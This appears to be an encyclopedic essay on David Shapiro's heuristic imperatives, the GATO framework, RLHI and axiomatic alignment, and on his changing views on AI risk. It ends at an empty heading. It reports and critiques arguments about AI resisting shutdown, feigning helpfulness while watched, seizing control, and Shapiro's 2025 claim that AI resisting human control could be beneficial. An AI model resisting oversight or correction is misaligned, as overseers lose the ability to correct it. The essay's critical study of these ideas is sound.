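# David Shapiro on axiomatic alignment and the convergence of AI values

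## Shapiro's three imperatives and the problem they address

David Shapiro is an American writer and YouTuber who covers artificial intelligence. His main contribution to AI safety is a proposal to give autonomous AI systems three standing aims: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. In 2023 he and a community of volunteers built on these aims to describe what they called axiomatic alignment, a state in which people and machines hold the same basic principles to be true or good. The proposal addresses a larger and older question of whether intelligent machines would develop good values by themselves or whether somebody has to give them those values.

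Shapiro spent about two decades in technology, much of it in cloud automation, before he turned to AI. He traced the turn to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in *David Shapiro on Post-Labor Economics*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show. He believed then (naively, he now thinks) that AI would inevitably kill everyone, and he began fine-tuning GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one's own. He started his YouTube channel to share this work, he said in the London Futurist podcast's *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro* (2025). In early 2023 he left his job to work on AI full time, according to a self-description on beSpacific. He also writes a Substack newsletter and puts his books and code on GitHub. His recent work is mostly about how an economy could run once people can no longer live by selling their labor.

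### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and to keep doing so as it becomes more capable. Part of the difficulty is specifying the goal. A programmer can define winning at chess exactly, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, let alone a good life. So developers train the system on a stand-in they can measure, and it gets good at the stand-in. OpenAI had a small case of this when it tuned GPT-2 to summarize text and hired people to judge the summaries. The judges wanted to work fast and could do so by picking summaries that copied from the article, so the model was rewarded for copying, which was not what the researchers had wanted.

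A copied summary does little harm, but the worry grows with systems much more capable than people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses that explain why. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, which *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?* retells, a paperclip factory sets a superintelligent machine to maximize paperclips, and the machine takes the goal literally and turns the whole universe into paperclips. It could understand what the factory's owners meant and still have no reason to care. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing only that superintelligent agents with essentially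 arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as energy, knowledge and survival. A machine meant to make paperclips and a machine meant to cure malaria would both fail if somebody switched them off too soon, and both would get further with more electricity and computers. Each therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, though nobody asked it to do either. If this claim and the orthogonality thesis are both right, intelligence alone does not guarantee a good goal, and even a goal that looks harmless can set a machine against people.

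### From core objective functions to heuristic imperatives

Shapiro focused on the machine's goals because he expected little from restraints. In *Benevolent by Design*, published in February 2022, he argued that a machine able to outthink the best human minds would eventually escape any containment they devised. Nations were already racing to build one, so he did not expect anyone to stop. Designers therefore needed principles that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would believe in and choose to keep.

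The three aims total six words, matching the book's subtitle, *Six words to safeguard humanity*. Before the book, Shapiro had listed the same aims as "core objective functions" in the notes to his *Core Objective Functions* project, along with a version of GPT-3 that he had fine-tuned on them in October 2021. Each training example paired a situation with one of the three functions, and the model had to generate a description of how the function applied, possible causes and suggested actions. In Shapiro's sample, someone is confused about how to apply to college and the function is "reduce suffering". The output lists a lack of mentors and anxiety as possible factors and recommends asking teachers, friends or a coach.

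By 2023 the aims had a wider scope and a new name. GATO's *Heuristic Imperatives*, a page from the alignment plan that Shapiro's community published that year, sets them out as follows:

1. Reduce suffering in the universe, which covers harm, pain, distress and inequality among all sentient beings.
2. Increase prosperity in the universe, which covers well-being, flourishing and economic growth for all life forms.
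3. Increase understanding in the universe, which covers knowledge, wisdom and better decisions, for machines as well as people.

Shapiro explained the change of name in a forum post, *What is a heuristic imperative?*, calling the old term "inaccurate and vague". In machine learning, an objective function is a quantity that a computer can calculate and increase or decrease, but nobody can calculate the suffering in the universe. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives good enough answers without exact calculation. Shapiro also uses the word to imply that the system learns. It is supposed to review its actions and refine its understanding of each aim, much as people refine their morals with experience.

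One reader of the post asked what suffering and prosperity are, and objected that every politician might endorse both aims and do nothing. The reply in the thread was that GPT-4 already understood these matters with more nuance than either party to the discussion. This is partly right, since language models handle vague words well in context, and the paperclip machine was dangerous because of an overly literal reading. But the reply only addresses doubts about comprehension, and a system that knows every sense of "prosperity" still has to choose which one to act on.

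Shapiro wanted three aims because single ones go wrong. In a video that Class Central's *Alignment Research* summarizes, he compared how GPT-3 and the open model GPT-NeoX handled objectives such as minimizing human suffering, maximizing future freedom of action and raising GDP, and discussed the unintended consequences. A machine whose only aim is to reduce suffering could do so by painlessly killing everything able to suffer. The aim of increasing prosperity is supposed to rule that out, although critics reply that a world without people might satisfy all three. Shapiro wants the machine to pursue the imperatives together and balance them, as a person balances several needs rather than spending the whole day eating.

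The three imperatives do not specify how to weigh one aim against another. Painful experiments on animals may increase understanding, for example, but the imperatives do not settle how much pain a given discovery is worth. In *Heuristic Imperatives Assessment Framework*, a community member, jormeijer, tried to make the balance measurable by writing test scenarios with a numerical weight on each criterion. In the sample format, recognizing harm has a weight of 0.9 and evaluating the effect on prosperity has a weight of 0.7. However, the author of each scenario picks the weights, so a person still makes the hard part of the judgment. The project page lists no scores for any model.

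Shapiro's imperatives also cover animals, other life and even machines, which is unusual because most writing on alignment is about how to make AI serve human beings. In a GATO video of May 2023, transcribed in the blog post *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI*, he described the target as "what all life needs". People share needs with other creatures, so there is no obvious reason to limit an ethic based on needs to our species. Such an ethic also gives people no special priority, so a system that took the wording seriously might side with farm animals against farmers, or with another machine against the person about to switch it off.

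### Training on principles instead of approval

To get the imperatives into a model, Shapiro proposes reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives (RLHI). He presents it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The early RLHF recipe had three stages. Developers first fine-tuned a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. People then compared pairs of the model's outputs, and developers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output people would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. Lambert acknowledges that the comparisons are a proxy, which developers use because nobody can write human preferences down precisely enough to optimize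 them directly.

Shapiro objects to the preferences themselves. "What humans want and what humans need are often very, very different," he said in the GATO video. OpenAI's trouble with summaries partly supports this, since it shows that the wrong output can win approval. The claim about needs is harder to support. Researchers can check whether a summary is good, but anyone who says what people need, as opposed to what they say they want, has to claim to know better than they do.

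The plan for RLHI starts with a dataset for training two judges: a discriminator, which gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a text fits the imperatives, and a comparator, which ranks one text against another. Developers test the judges on a set of well-established prompts, called "standard candles" in the plan. The judges then label new data without human help. Developers train new language models on that data and check whether they discriminate better than the old ones. If they do, the cycle can repeat, a process Shapiro's group called a flywheel of perpetual self-improvement.

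RLHI replaces the human preference ratings used in RLHF with the verdicts of a model trained to apply three principles. This moves human judgment to an earlier point, since somebody still has to decide which responses in the first dataset reduce suffering, and the flywheel will copy those decisions, including any mistakes, into everything that follows. The plan also addresses a related danger, mesa-optimization, in which a model learns an easier goal that resembles the intended one. It has several specialized models work together so that no single one can mislead the whole system. This should help when the models fail in different ways, but it will help much less if they all learned from the same flawed labels.

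### What the tests found

Neither Shapiro nor his community appears to have published results from a model trained through the full RLHI cycle. Their published tests are smaller and earlier. In *Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI*, Shapiro reported "early success" with the 2021 fine-tune and suggested feeding its output into a chatbot's internal thoughts to push the chatbot towards prosocial decisions. He expected it to disagree with destructive wishes such as acquiring weapons. He offered a demonstration but no measurements, and said the dataset was limited.

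A more systematic attempt is *AGI Alignment Experiments*, which Shapiro posted on OpenAI's developer forum. His prompt described GPT-3 as RAVEN, an AGI with global presence that could do anything. One version of the prompt gave RAVEN the three imperatives, another gave it the single goal of maximizing humans' future freedom of action, and a third gave it no goal. For twenty rounds, a program prompted the model for RAVEN's thoughts, summarized everything so far and put the summary into the next prompt. Shapiro ran each version on the base GPT-3 model, which had only learned to continue text from the internet, and on a model further trained to follow instructions.

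| Goal in the prompt | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three imperatives | Kept returning to its goals; stuck in a loop by round 20 | Stable list of moral principles, very repetitive |
| Freedom of action | Drifted into fiction and a book review | Settled on gathering data to predict the future |
| None | Drifted, with grandiose talk about its own power | Cheerful, wanted to help people |

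Shapiro concluded that the imperatives create a self-stabilizing system even in an unaligned model. The samples partly support this, because among the base-model runs only the one with the imperatives kept returning to its purpose. But in the last round of that run, the output included a proposal to drop prosperity from the list, followed by nearly the same sentence repeated until it hit the length limit. Staying on topic is also a weak test of alignment. RAVEN had no decisions to make, and Shapiro reported one run for each combination and judged the results by reading them.

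The right-hand column is the bigger problem for his conclusion, because instruction-tuned GPT-3 was benign even with no goal. Ordinary tuning therefore seems to explain most of the benign behavior that Shapiro credited to the imperatives. And since the imperatives were only text in a prompt, the experiment cannot show what would happen if developers trained them into a model. A follow-up in the same thread compared GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX on various objectives. The two failed in similar ways, and neither engaged with the more complex objectives. All of these models are now several generations old.

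### GATO

Training belongs to the bottom layer of GATO, the Global Alignment Taxonomy Omnibus, which Shapiro offered as an alternative to a moratorium on AI development. GATO has seven layers, each broader than the one before. Layer one is the alignment of single models, through RLHI and open datasets. Layer two is the design of autonomous systems built from those models, and layer three is decentralized networks in which aligned systems cooperate to shut out misaligned ones. Layers four to seven are adoption by corporations, national regulation, an international body modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and global consensus. *Shapiro's GATO*, a blog post by someone who had worked on policy at local, national and international level, called it the best set of proposals the writer had come across but found the later layers less convincing, citing the record of the UN climate conferences.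 Axiomatic alignment appears in layer one as a key goal of RLHI. Developers train models on enough data consistent with the imperatives that the models come to treat them as fundamental truths. The community also used the term for principles that an AI might come to accept by itself.

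## What axiomatic alignment means

The term "axiomatic alignment" can therefore mean that developers train the principles into a model, or that an AI system arrives at them through its own learning.

### Training and discovery

The training sense comes from the main text of GATO, where the aim is to "instill these principles as axiomatic beliefs". A model with such beliefs would take it for granted that reducing suffering is right, much as most people do. The community hoped the model would then keep to the imperatives as it went on learning, however complex its tasks became.

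The discovery sense comes from GATO Framework's *Axiomatic Alignment*, a guide on the same website, where the term means a "potential consensus on fundamental principles" between humans and AGI. Developers need not program these principles directly, because an AGI may find them advantageous or even vital to its own operation. The guide is unsigned, and one passage opens with "Sure, we can certainly consider more derivative axioms", which reads like a chatbot's reply to a request for more examples. Shapiro used the term himself in a video called *Axiomatic Alignment: A critical component to Utopia and the Control Problem*, but the guide is better evidence of what his community was willing to publish than of what he thinks.

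Axiomatic alignment is an engineering aim in the training sense and a prediction in the discovery sense, and evidence for one need not support the other. Suppose a lab trains a model on a million examples that condemn suffering, and the model then condemns suffering reliably. The lab has achieved its aim, but it has learned nothing about whether a model with different training would have reached the same view. Conversely, if an AI worked out the axioms unprompted, that would not show that RLHI can instill them in a model that hadn't worked them out.

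This makes today's language models poor evidence for the discovery sense. Developers train them on text by people, most of whom think suffering is bad, and then tune them to be helpful and harmless. A model's statement that suffering is bad may therefore only reflect its training. A clean test would need a capable system trained without human moral opinions, but excluding those opinions would remove most of the text that makes these systems capable.

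The guide also blurs the distinction by recommending that designers build an AGI "to identify and value these principles" through its learning. If the designers arrange the learning so that it leads to the axioms, the AI reaches them because they trained it to, which may be good engineering but is still alignment in the training sense.

The two senses do affect each other in one way. Developers want trained axioms to survive further learning, which is easier if learning tends to lead towards those axioms anyway. Otherwise, training has to keep the model from drifting away from them.

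Shapiro has since proposed an approach that fits neither sense, because the agent would read its principles from a file instead of absorbing them in training or working them out. Writing on Substack as daveshap, in *Clawdbot Attacks!*, he recommended the three imperatives for Clawdbot, a framework for AI agents that work with little or no supervision. Users would write them into a constitution file, a document of principles for the agent to follow. "Model training not required," he added. He called the imperatives a "meta-stable attractor", roughly a state that an agent tends to settle back into, and predicted that an agent that copied itself would make its successor more aligned than it was. He credited a team called AgentForge with testing this in competitions but gave no results. Anyone who can edit the constitution file, possibly including the agent, can delete the imperatives.

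### Primary and derivative axioms

The primary axioms are "suffering is bad", "prosperity is good" and "understanding is good". Each matches one of the three imperatives, but an axiom is a belief about what is good or bad, while an imperative is an instruction to act. *What is a heuristic imperative?* gives the example of a politician who accepts the axiom that suffering is bad but ignores the imperative by doing nothing.

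According to the guide, an AGI can be expected to recognize other axioms, derived from the primary ones, as its understanding deepens. These are the main derived axioms:

| Derivative axiom | Derived from | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy is good | Prosperity | People and AGI both need energy to function |
| Liberty is good | Prosperity, understanding | Agents who are free to pursue their goals, within reason, prosper and learn more |
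| Cooperation is good | All three | People and AGI can achieve more together than alone |
| Consent is good | Suffering, prosperity | Asking permission prevents harm and respects autonomy |
| Privacy is good | Suffering | Misuse of personal information causes distress |
| Truth is good | Understanding | Accurate understanding depends on truth |

Fairness, sustainability and creativity follow in the same way. The guide links sustainability to both prosperity and the derivative axiom "energy is good."

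These axioms differ from axioms in logic, where rules of inference determine what follows from the statements a system takes as given. Anyone who accepts a logical system's axioms and rules has to accept what is proved from them. The guide has no rules of inference. It relies on claims about cause and effect, such as that privacy is good because it usually prevents distress. That argument doesn't cover the exceptions. Someone who secretly reads a stranger's diary and never tells anyone causes no distress, so the argument gives no reason to object.

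The same method can produce the opposite conclusion. An AI that watched everyone all the time could find people in pain sooner and would learn a lot about human life. "Surveillance is good" can therefore be derived at least as well as "privacy is good", and from two primary axioms instead of one. The AI would need a rule of priority to choose between them, and the guide doesn't have one.

The status of energy changes within the scheme. At first, "The Primacy of Energy" and the pursuit of knowledge are the two opening examples of axioms that humans and AI share. Later, energy is a derivative axiom that follows from "prosperity is good". The content of the claim changes along with its position. A change of position alone might be harmless, since logicians can choose different starting points for the same theory. But the opening example is the fact that people and machines need energy, while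 "Energy is good" is a value judgment that doesn't follow from that fact without a further claim about whose needs matter.

Some researchers use the word more strictly. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, model axioms as statements about decisions, such as ethical constraints. "Never share a patient's records without permission" would qualify, because one can check whether a decision complies with it. With "Suffering is bad", somebody would first have to work out which decisions it forbids. Even with formal axioms, Abramowitz and Mattei found a tension between using them to make decisions and using them to evaluate decisions. They urge exceptional care in training models on data about decisions, which is close to what RLHI would involve.

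Vague value words are also a problem outside Shapiro's circle. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker complained that terms like "freedom" do not specify how or when they apply. The example was an instruction in the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude to choose the response that most supports "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". So Shapiro's axioms are about as precise as some principles that a leading developer has used. Still, his earlier word, "heuristic", describes them better than "axiom", because people expect a rule of thumb to have exceptions.

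### From a shared need to cooperation

According to the guide, energy is common ground because humans and AI both need it, so both have an interest in using it efficiently and preserving it. They do share that interest, but their shared need may also lead them to compete for energy.

Suppose a region has 100 units of energy. Its people need 60, an AI system can use all 100, and both accept the axiom that energy is good. Both could keep believing it whether the people get 60 units, 50, or none, with the rest going to the AI. The axiom even gives the AI a reason to want the people's share.

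A supply of 160 units would satisfy both sides, and their shared interest might well lead them to build new power plants together. This is the best argument for the guide's position. But the peace would last only until the AI found a use for a 101st unit, which it probably will if it can run more copies of itself.

The primary axioms help somewhat more than "energy is good". If the people get only 50 units, some of them will go cold, so "suffering is bad" favors giving them at least 60. But the AI could reply that it would use the other 10 units to cure a disease that hurts more people than the cold does, and it might be right. To settle this, the two sides need to agree on how to weigh harms against each other and on who decides, and neither the primary nor the derivative axioms cover this.

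Bargaining power may matter more than shared belief. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "power, almost by definition, is useful for lots of values." He was discussing an AI that has a real opportunity to take control and cares about how the world turns out in the long run. Such an AI will often get more of what it wants by controlling everything than by serving someone else's will. Carlsmith called this a very specific scenario and contrasted it with one in which power is more widely distributed. In the energy example, an AI has good reason to negotiate if people can refuse to supply it, but much less if it controls the power plants, even though the axiom is the same in both cases.

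Another problem with the guide's two opening examples is that almost any capable agent would seek energy and knowledge under instrumental convergence, whatever its final goal. The paperclip machine would accept both axioms, so agreement on them cannot distinguish a friendly AI from a dangerous one.

The guide concedes much of this. Just after deriving "cooperation is good", it adds that "this agreement does not guarantee cooperation or the absence of problematic competition". This is a large concession, because the guide earlier calls axiomatic alignment a way of "ensuring AGI actions are in sync with human interests".

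### Agreement among people

The guide concludes that "we humans must align on these axioms ourselves". According to the guide, a society that practices consent, truth and fairness would give AGI an example to learn from. This fits the training sense of axiomatic alignment, because a model learns from what people write and do. It fits the discovery sense less well, because an AGI that would accept the axioms for their usefulness to it should accept them whether or not people agree on them.

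People already more or less agree on the primary axioms, since hardly anyone defends suffering for its own sake. They disagree about how to apply them, for example whether a chicken's suffering should stop them from eating it, or whether a poor country should accept pollution to get richer. The guide sets no standard for how much of this disagreement people would have to resolve first.

Lara Scheibling and David Rostcheck took up the term "axiomatic alignment" outside the GATO community and treated agreement as something to negotiate. In an incomplete draft, they apply it to any system that establishes "universal principles both humans and AI can agree on". Their guiding principle is a society in which all participants, including AIs, are subjects and not objects. To reach consensus, people would have to find out what the AIs value, so they recommend thinking of alignment teams as "encounter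 teams". The draft belongs with a longer paper of theirs. In that paper's abstract, as Rostcheck posted it, they suggest treating alignment as a problem for social science.

Their version differs from both of the GATO community's. Humans choose the axioms in the training sense and the AI finds them in the discovery sense, but here the two sides negotiate, and either may have to give something up. Scheibling and Rostcheck also reject static lists of rules, citing Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which three sensible-looking laws conflict. They still judged Shapiro's imperatives "the best currently known alignment system". A single unfinished draft is weak evidence of wider adoption, but it shows that people can use the term without keeping the details of GATO.

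### An AI that cannot suffer

"Suffering is bad" is the hardest of the primary axioms to share with a machine. The guide says it is unclear whether an AGI could suffer, but that if one ever did, the axiom would "then become mutually applicable". This implies that one of the three supposedly universal axioms may not yet be mutual. Until it is, the guide proposes designing AGI systems to recognize and avoid suffering in others. This plan is reasonable, but it belongs to the training sense of axiomatic alignment.

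"Prosperity is good" has a similar problem. The guide takes prosperity to mean well-being and flourishing for living things, and suggests that for an AGI it means efficient function and system health. People and an AGI could therefore agree that prosperity is good but mean different things by it.

Been Kim, who studies how to make AI systems understandable to people, is more pessimistic about common ground. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim compared alignment to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for something that grows between people over time and that outsiders cannot grasp without learning a good deal about Korean culture. Kim argued that alignment is harder still because "we don't even share very basic principles" with machines, such as having families and wanting to survive. Survival is a debatable example, since an AI may want to keep running so that it can finish a task, though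 this is not the same as valuing survival as people do.

The community would reply to such worries that the imperatives, as GATO sets them out, cover all life forms, so an AI that feels nothing would still have to take into account the pain of everything that does. This answers what the AI ought to care about, but it gives no reason why an AI that had never suffered would come to care. The reply therefore supports axiomatic alignment in the training sense but not in the discovery sense.

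### A world without people

The best-known objection to the imperatives appears on the forum LessWrong, where a post called *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment* proposed giving an AI Shapiro's three aims before any others and asked how this could fail. The objection reads: "AI is prosperous and all-knowing. No people, hence zero suffering." This outcome would meet all three aims, because understanding is as high as it can go, the AI is prospering, and nobody is in pain.

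Shapiro's call for balance among the three aims is a partial answer. The second aim, prosperity, covers all life forms, including humans, so removing us would set it back. Scheibling and Rostcheck develop this point, arguing that because the three aims are in tension, the AI has to abandon solutions that serve one aim well at the expense of the others. They also think "increase" is safer than "maximize", since a machine told to maximize one thing will sacrifice everything else to it.

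The two words differ less than they seem to. If any increase is enough, the AI has no reason to prefer a large improvement in human life to a tiny one. If larger increases are better, the AI is again looking for the largest it can get.

Balance is not a full answer because it allows losses for some to be offset by gains for others. If the AI adds up prosperity across the universe, a vast population of thriving machines could outweigh the loss of eight billion people. Extending concern to all life can make matters worse for us, since many wild and farmed animals might do better without people. The guide derives "consent is good" and "liberty is good" from the primary axioms, so it is unclear how they could protect people by overriding a result that serves those axioms better.

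The danger is greatest if reducing suffering ranks first. Knutsson and Vinding describe a family of ethical views that give it foremost priority. In the simplest of these, reducing suffering is our only moral obligation. An AI with that view would not object to creating the empty world if it could do so painlessly. Shapiro does not rank reducing suffering first, but he doesn't rule out doing so either. To exclude the empty world, his scheme would need another principle, such as that no gain elsewhere can justify killing the people who already exist, and a rule giving that principle priority.

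Another commenter in the LessWrong thread thought the imperatives were a decent starting point for AI at the time and suitable for a model's constitution, but "thoroughly insufficient". The commenter worried more about adversarial examples than about the wording. Adversarial examples are unusual inputs that make a model behave in ways its training was supposed to prevent. Because of them, even a completely correct description of human values might not produce acceptable behavior in every case.

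## How Shapiro's position changed in 2023 and 2024

In spring 2023 Shapiro thought people would have to make AI safe on purpose, by training models on the imperatives and organizing everyone else around GATO. A year later he was counting on market competition for much of that safety. Later still, he claimed that intelligence itself leads to good values.

### Spring 2023: training and a worldwide program

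Shapiro presented GATO in May 2023 as a plan that anyone could join, from people who saw no problem yet to people who expected everyone to die. He already rejected a moratorium. In the video transcribed in *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI*, he said language models were spreading too fast for anyone to stop, so "let's ride this wave". His video on axiomatic alignment appears to date from the same year.

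GATO already used incentives as well as training. Its third layer, the networks that shut out misaligned systems, was an attempt to reward good behavior. In 2024, Shapiro came to expect more from incentives that nobody had designed for safety.

### July 2024: domestication

On July 1, 2024, Shapiro released the video "How to Domesticate a new AI Species - Solving Alignment with Structural Incentives". Four days later he argued in his newsletter that AI is fairly easy to align and that the real danger is a "terminal race condition", in which competition pushes countries and companies to put speed ahead of safety. He ranked bioweapons, not rogue AI, as the top existential risk, according to Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, a third-party catalog of short summaries of his newsletter.

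Only the title of the July video is available as evidence of its contents, but Shapiro's later writing contains an argument of the same kind. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will not appear suddenly in one lab. Developers will get there gradually, through many generations of products.
2. Other people shape each generation. In September 2024 he named consumer markets, businesses, government regulation, the military and the scientific community.
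3. These groups favor AI that does what they want. In *My P(DOOM) is now 12.70%*, Shapiro (2024) distinguished "autonomous" AI, which works unsupervised on goals that people set, from "agentic" AI, which pursues goals of its own. He expected the market to keep selecting the autonomous kind.
4. Repeated selection makes AI steadily better suited to people, much as wolves became dogs. Alignment comes out of the whole process, so no lab has to solve it in advance.

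This argument has some merit. A company whose chatbot defied its customers would lose them, and the next chatbot would be more obliging. But buyers can only select on what they can see. Suppose one model helps people because it cares about them, and another helps because helpful models get deployed. If they behave identically while customers are watching, they will sell equally well, and the market can't favor the first. Dog breeders have the same problem in principle, but unlike a dog, a very capable AI might work out what it is being selected for.

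Shapiro's later posts supply some evidence for this worry. In March 2025 he argued that developers had deliberately "domesticated" chatbots, changing how they come across to avoid alarming users. In April 2026 he argued that the leading chatbots were getting worse for users even as their test scores rose. Personal Learnings lists the causes he gave: pressure to save on computing, fear of legal liability, and overcorrection for made-up answers. So the incentives are real, but they don't reliably favor users, let alone everyone else.

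His 2023 objection to human feedback also applies to markets, which reward what people want, or at least what they will pay for, rather than what they need.

Even perfect selection for obedience would not produce benevolence, because an obedient system serves whoever controls it. That could be someone trying to make a bioweapon, the danger Shapiro put first.

### August 2024: from riding the wave to speeding it up

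Shapiro then released two videos, "Pausing AI is a spectacularly bad idea" on August 14 and "I'm an accelerationist" on August 16. He gave his reasons in a newsletter post, *The Case for Accelerationism*, on August 19. According to Personal Learnings' summary, he argued that a pause was unworkable because China would keep building its underlying capacity and America would not give up its lead. He also made a moral case for speed, arguing that AI might relieve suffering and help the world avoid climate tipping points. His stated aim was to "maximize AI research man-hours per day".

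He had therefore opposed a pause for at least 15 months, but his wish to speed up AI development was new. In 2023 he had taken the speed of development as given and tried to steer where it went, whereas he now treated speed as good in itself, or close to it. This is hard to reconcile with his July post. If the main danger is that competitors neglect safety to get ahead, adding more researchers seems likely to make it worse, unless a good share of them work on safety.

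On September 6, however, he listed developments that would justify a pause, including a spike in unemployment caused by AI, AI-designed bioweapons and social destabilization. He preferred treaties with red lines and monitoring bodies, modeled on the Outer Space Treaty, to airstrikes on data centers. Such triggers may come too late, since a pause that starts after an AI has designed a bioweapon can only prevent later ones.

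### The 12.70% estimate

P(doom) is an informal term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction. Shapiro's estimate had been around 30%. On August 21, 2024, he announced that he had lowered it to 12.70%, and he repeated this in a video on August 26. He explained that he had been talking to people who wanted a pause in AI development or thought extinction was inevitable, and that he had become far less worried while trying to build the best version of their argument.

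He broke the danger into four conditions, or gates, and assumed that superintelligence would wipe out humanity only if all four held. He polled his audience on each gate, took a weighted average of the answers for each, and multiplied the four averages. He added his own guesses at the end of the post.

| Gate | Audience | Shapiro's own guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soon: superintelligence arrives within ten years | 65% | 40% |
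| Agentic: it pursues its own goals | 70.25% | 20% |
| Uncontrollable: people cannot keep it in check | 68.25% | 80% |
| Hostile: it deliberately eradicates humanity | 40.75% | 30% |
| All four | 12.70% | 1.92% |

The headline figure thus comes from his audience, and his own estimate is much lower. He adopted the audience's figure because he thinks the crowd is often right when he is wrong. The drop from 30% to 12.70% therefore compares his earlier personal estimate with the product of four polls, and doesn't measure how much his own view changed.

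Most of the gap between the two columns comes from the agency estimates. If Shapiro had used his audience's figure for agency and kept his other three guesses, his result would have been 6.7%. He based his low agency figure on the domestication argument. He saw no evidence that AI was developing goals of its own, and he expected market pressure to produce failsafes that kept human goals first.

The arithmetic is right, but the method has problems. To multiply the gates, one needs the probability of each given that the earlier ones hold:

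P(doom) = P(soon) × P(agentic, if soon) × P(uncontrollable, if soon and agentic) × P(hostile, if all three)

Shapiro's own 80% is a figure of this kind, since it assumed that superintelligence came quickly and was fully agentic. It is much less clear that his audience answered with the same condition in mind. People asked whether superintelligence will be hostile may be picturing many kinds, including obedient ones. If the same people would put hostility at 60% for a machine that had its own goals and had escaped control, the total would be 18.7%.

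The first gate also assigns zero risk to superintelligence that arrives later. Shapiro argues that superintelligence after 2034 would probably rest on new methods, about which nobody can say much today. But that makes the risk uncertain rather than zero. Without this gate, the audience's figure is 19.5% and his own is 4.8%.

The last gate in Shapiro's estimate is also narrow. He assumed that a superintelligence would be too capable to kill people by accident, so extinction would have to be deliberate. He counted a deliberate choice to kill people over resources as hostile, but a machine that ruined the climate while cooling its computers, indifferent to who died, would not obviously qualify. He also left malicious people out of the estimate, although he had called bioweapons the top existential risk the month before.

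When Shapiro asked his audience directly whether AI would kill everyone, the average answer was 37.5%, about three times the multiplied figure. He took this as a sign that people are calmer once they look at each step. That may be true, but multiplying four numbers below 100% always gives a result smaller than any of them. Shapiro himself pointed out that 80% at every gate gives only about 41%. A model with six gates would have given a lower number without any new evidence about AI.

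Shapiro acknowledged much of this, writing that the study had "MANY flaws" and that he hoped universities or think tanks would do it better. The post is good evidence that he had become less afraid, but the calculation gives others little reason to be less afraid.

### Curiosity, and "AI is already benevolent"

The post also shows a change in what he meant by axiomatic alignment. In 2023 understanding had been one of three primary axioms, but when he explained his 30% for hostility, he wrote of "axiomatic alignment (curiosity)", using curiosity to represent the whole idea. He had introduced the curiosity argument on August 11, in a post on whether human existence is good. Personal Learnings summarizes his argument that a universe with humans in it is more interesting, so a curious machine has a reason to want us around.

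Shapiro saw a problem with this, since humans drive other species extinct and so may make the universe less varied overall. Another problem is that curiosity about people gives a machine a reason to keep some of them, but not to treat them well. Scientists, for example, have mistreated animals they found fascinating.

Shapiro released two more videos that week. The first, *Steelmanning the Doomer Argument*, came out on August 23 and covers the case for doom. Its chapter headings include bioweapons, the terminal race condition, a "window of conflict" and "machine wars", but they don't show which of these he found convincing. On August 24 he released "AI is already benevolent", which My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Artificial Intelligence Masterclass* lists as a supercut of a podcast with Julia McCoy. McCoy's show, Humanity Unchained, describes an interview with him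 about his GPT-2 experiments, his book and whether benevolent AGI is feasible. It isn't clear from the video's title or that description which systems were supposed to be benevolent already.

His August 25 newsletter, *Claude is a Benevolent Entity*, is more informative. In it he claimed that Anthropic had effectively solved alignment, and he reproduced a long conversation in which Claude reasoned about preserving species and designing benevolent successors. *Personal Learnings* calls the claim overstated because it rests on a single conversation, which seems right. Even if he was correct about Claude, Anthropic had trained it to behave well, so its good behavior fits his 2023 position better than the idea that intelligence produces benevolence on its own.

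### When intelligence became the safeguard

In August 2024, Shapiro was not confident that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be benevolent. In his post that month, he first put the chance of hostility at "around 50%", writing that there were as many arguments on one side as on the other, and then gave 30% at the end. In September he published a list of postulates against doom that included "protective intelligence", which may be an early version of the idea that intelligence leads to benevolence. In October he was exploring a different idea, that training models to be aligned might be unnecessary because monitoring, regulation and the design of the wider system could keep even unaligned models safe.

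Shapiro first stated the position clearly on February 12, 2025, in a newsletter post and video called *AI Will Resist Human Control — And That Could Be Exactly What We Need*. He was responding to research by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that larger language models have more coherent values and are harder to steer. The findings alarmed them but encouraged Shapiro, who argued that intelligent systems tend towards coherence, that coherence leads to universal and beneficial values, and that models may therefore become aligned on their own as they improve. According to Video Highlight's *AI Will Resist Human Control*, a machine-made summary of the video, he thought leaving AI at its present level could be more dangerous than making it smarter, because smarter systems would be harder for corrupt people to manipulate.

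According to Video Highlight, Shapiro said he had already predicted that values would emerge in larger models, so he did not present his position as a change of mind. It partly continues his earlier work. In his 2022 book he looked for principles that an AGI would choose to keep, and his community's guide expected an AGI to find the axioms for itself. But an AGI that keeps the good values it was given achieves much less than one that arrives at them alone.

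Shapiro had reversed his position on control. In August 2024, he counted an AI with its own goals among the four gates to extinction and relied on the market to select against it. Six months later, he argued that an AI that resisted human control might save humanity. The two arguments don't fit together well. If customers keep choosing obedient systems, AI should become easier to steer. But if greater intelligence makes AI refuse bad orders, customers who want obedience won't get it.

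### Statements in 2025 and 2026

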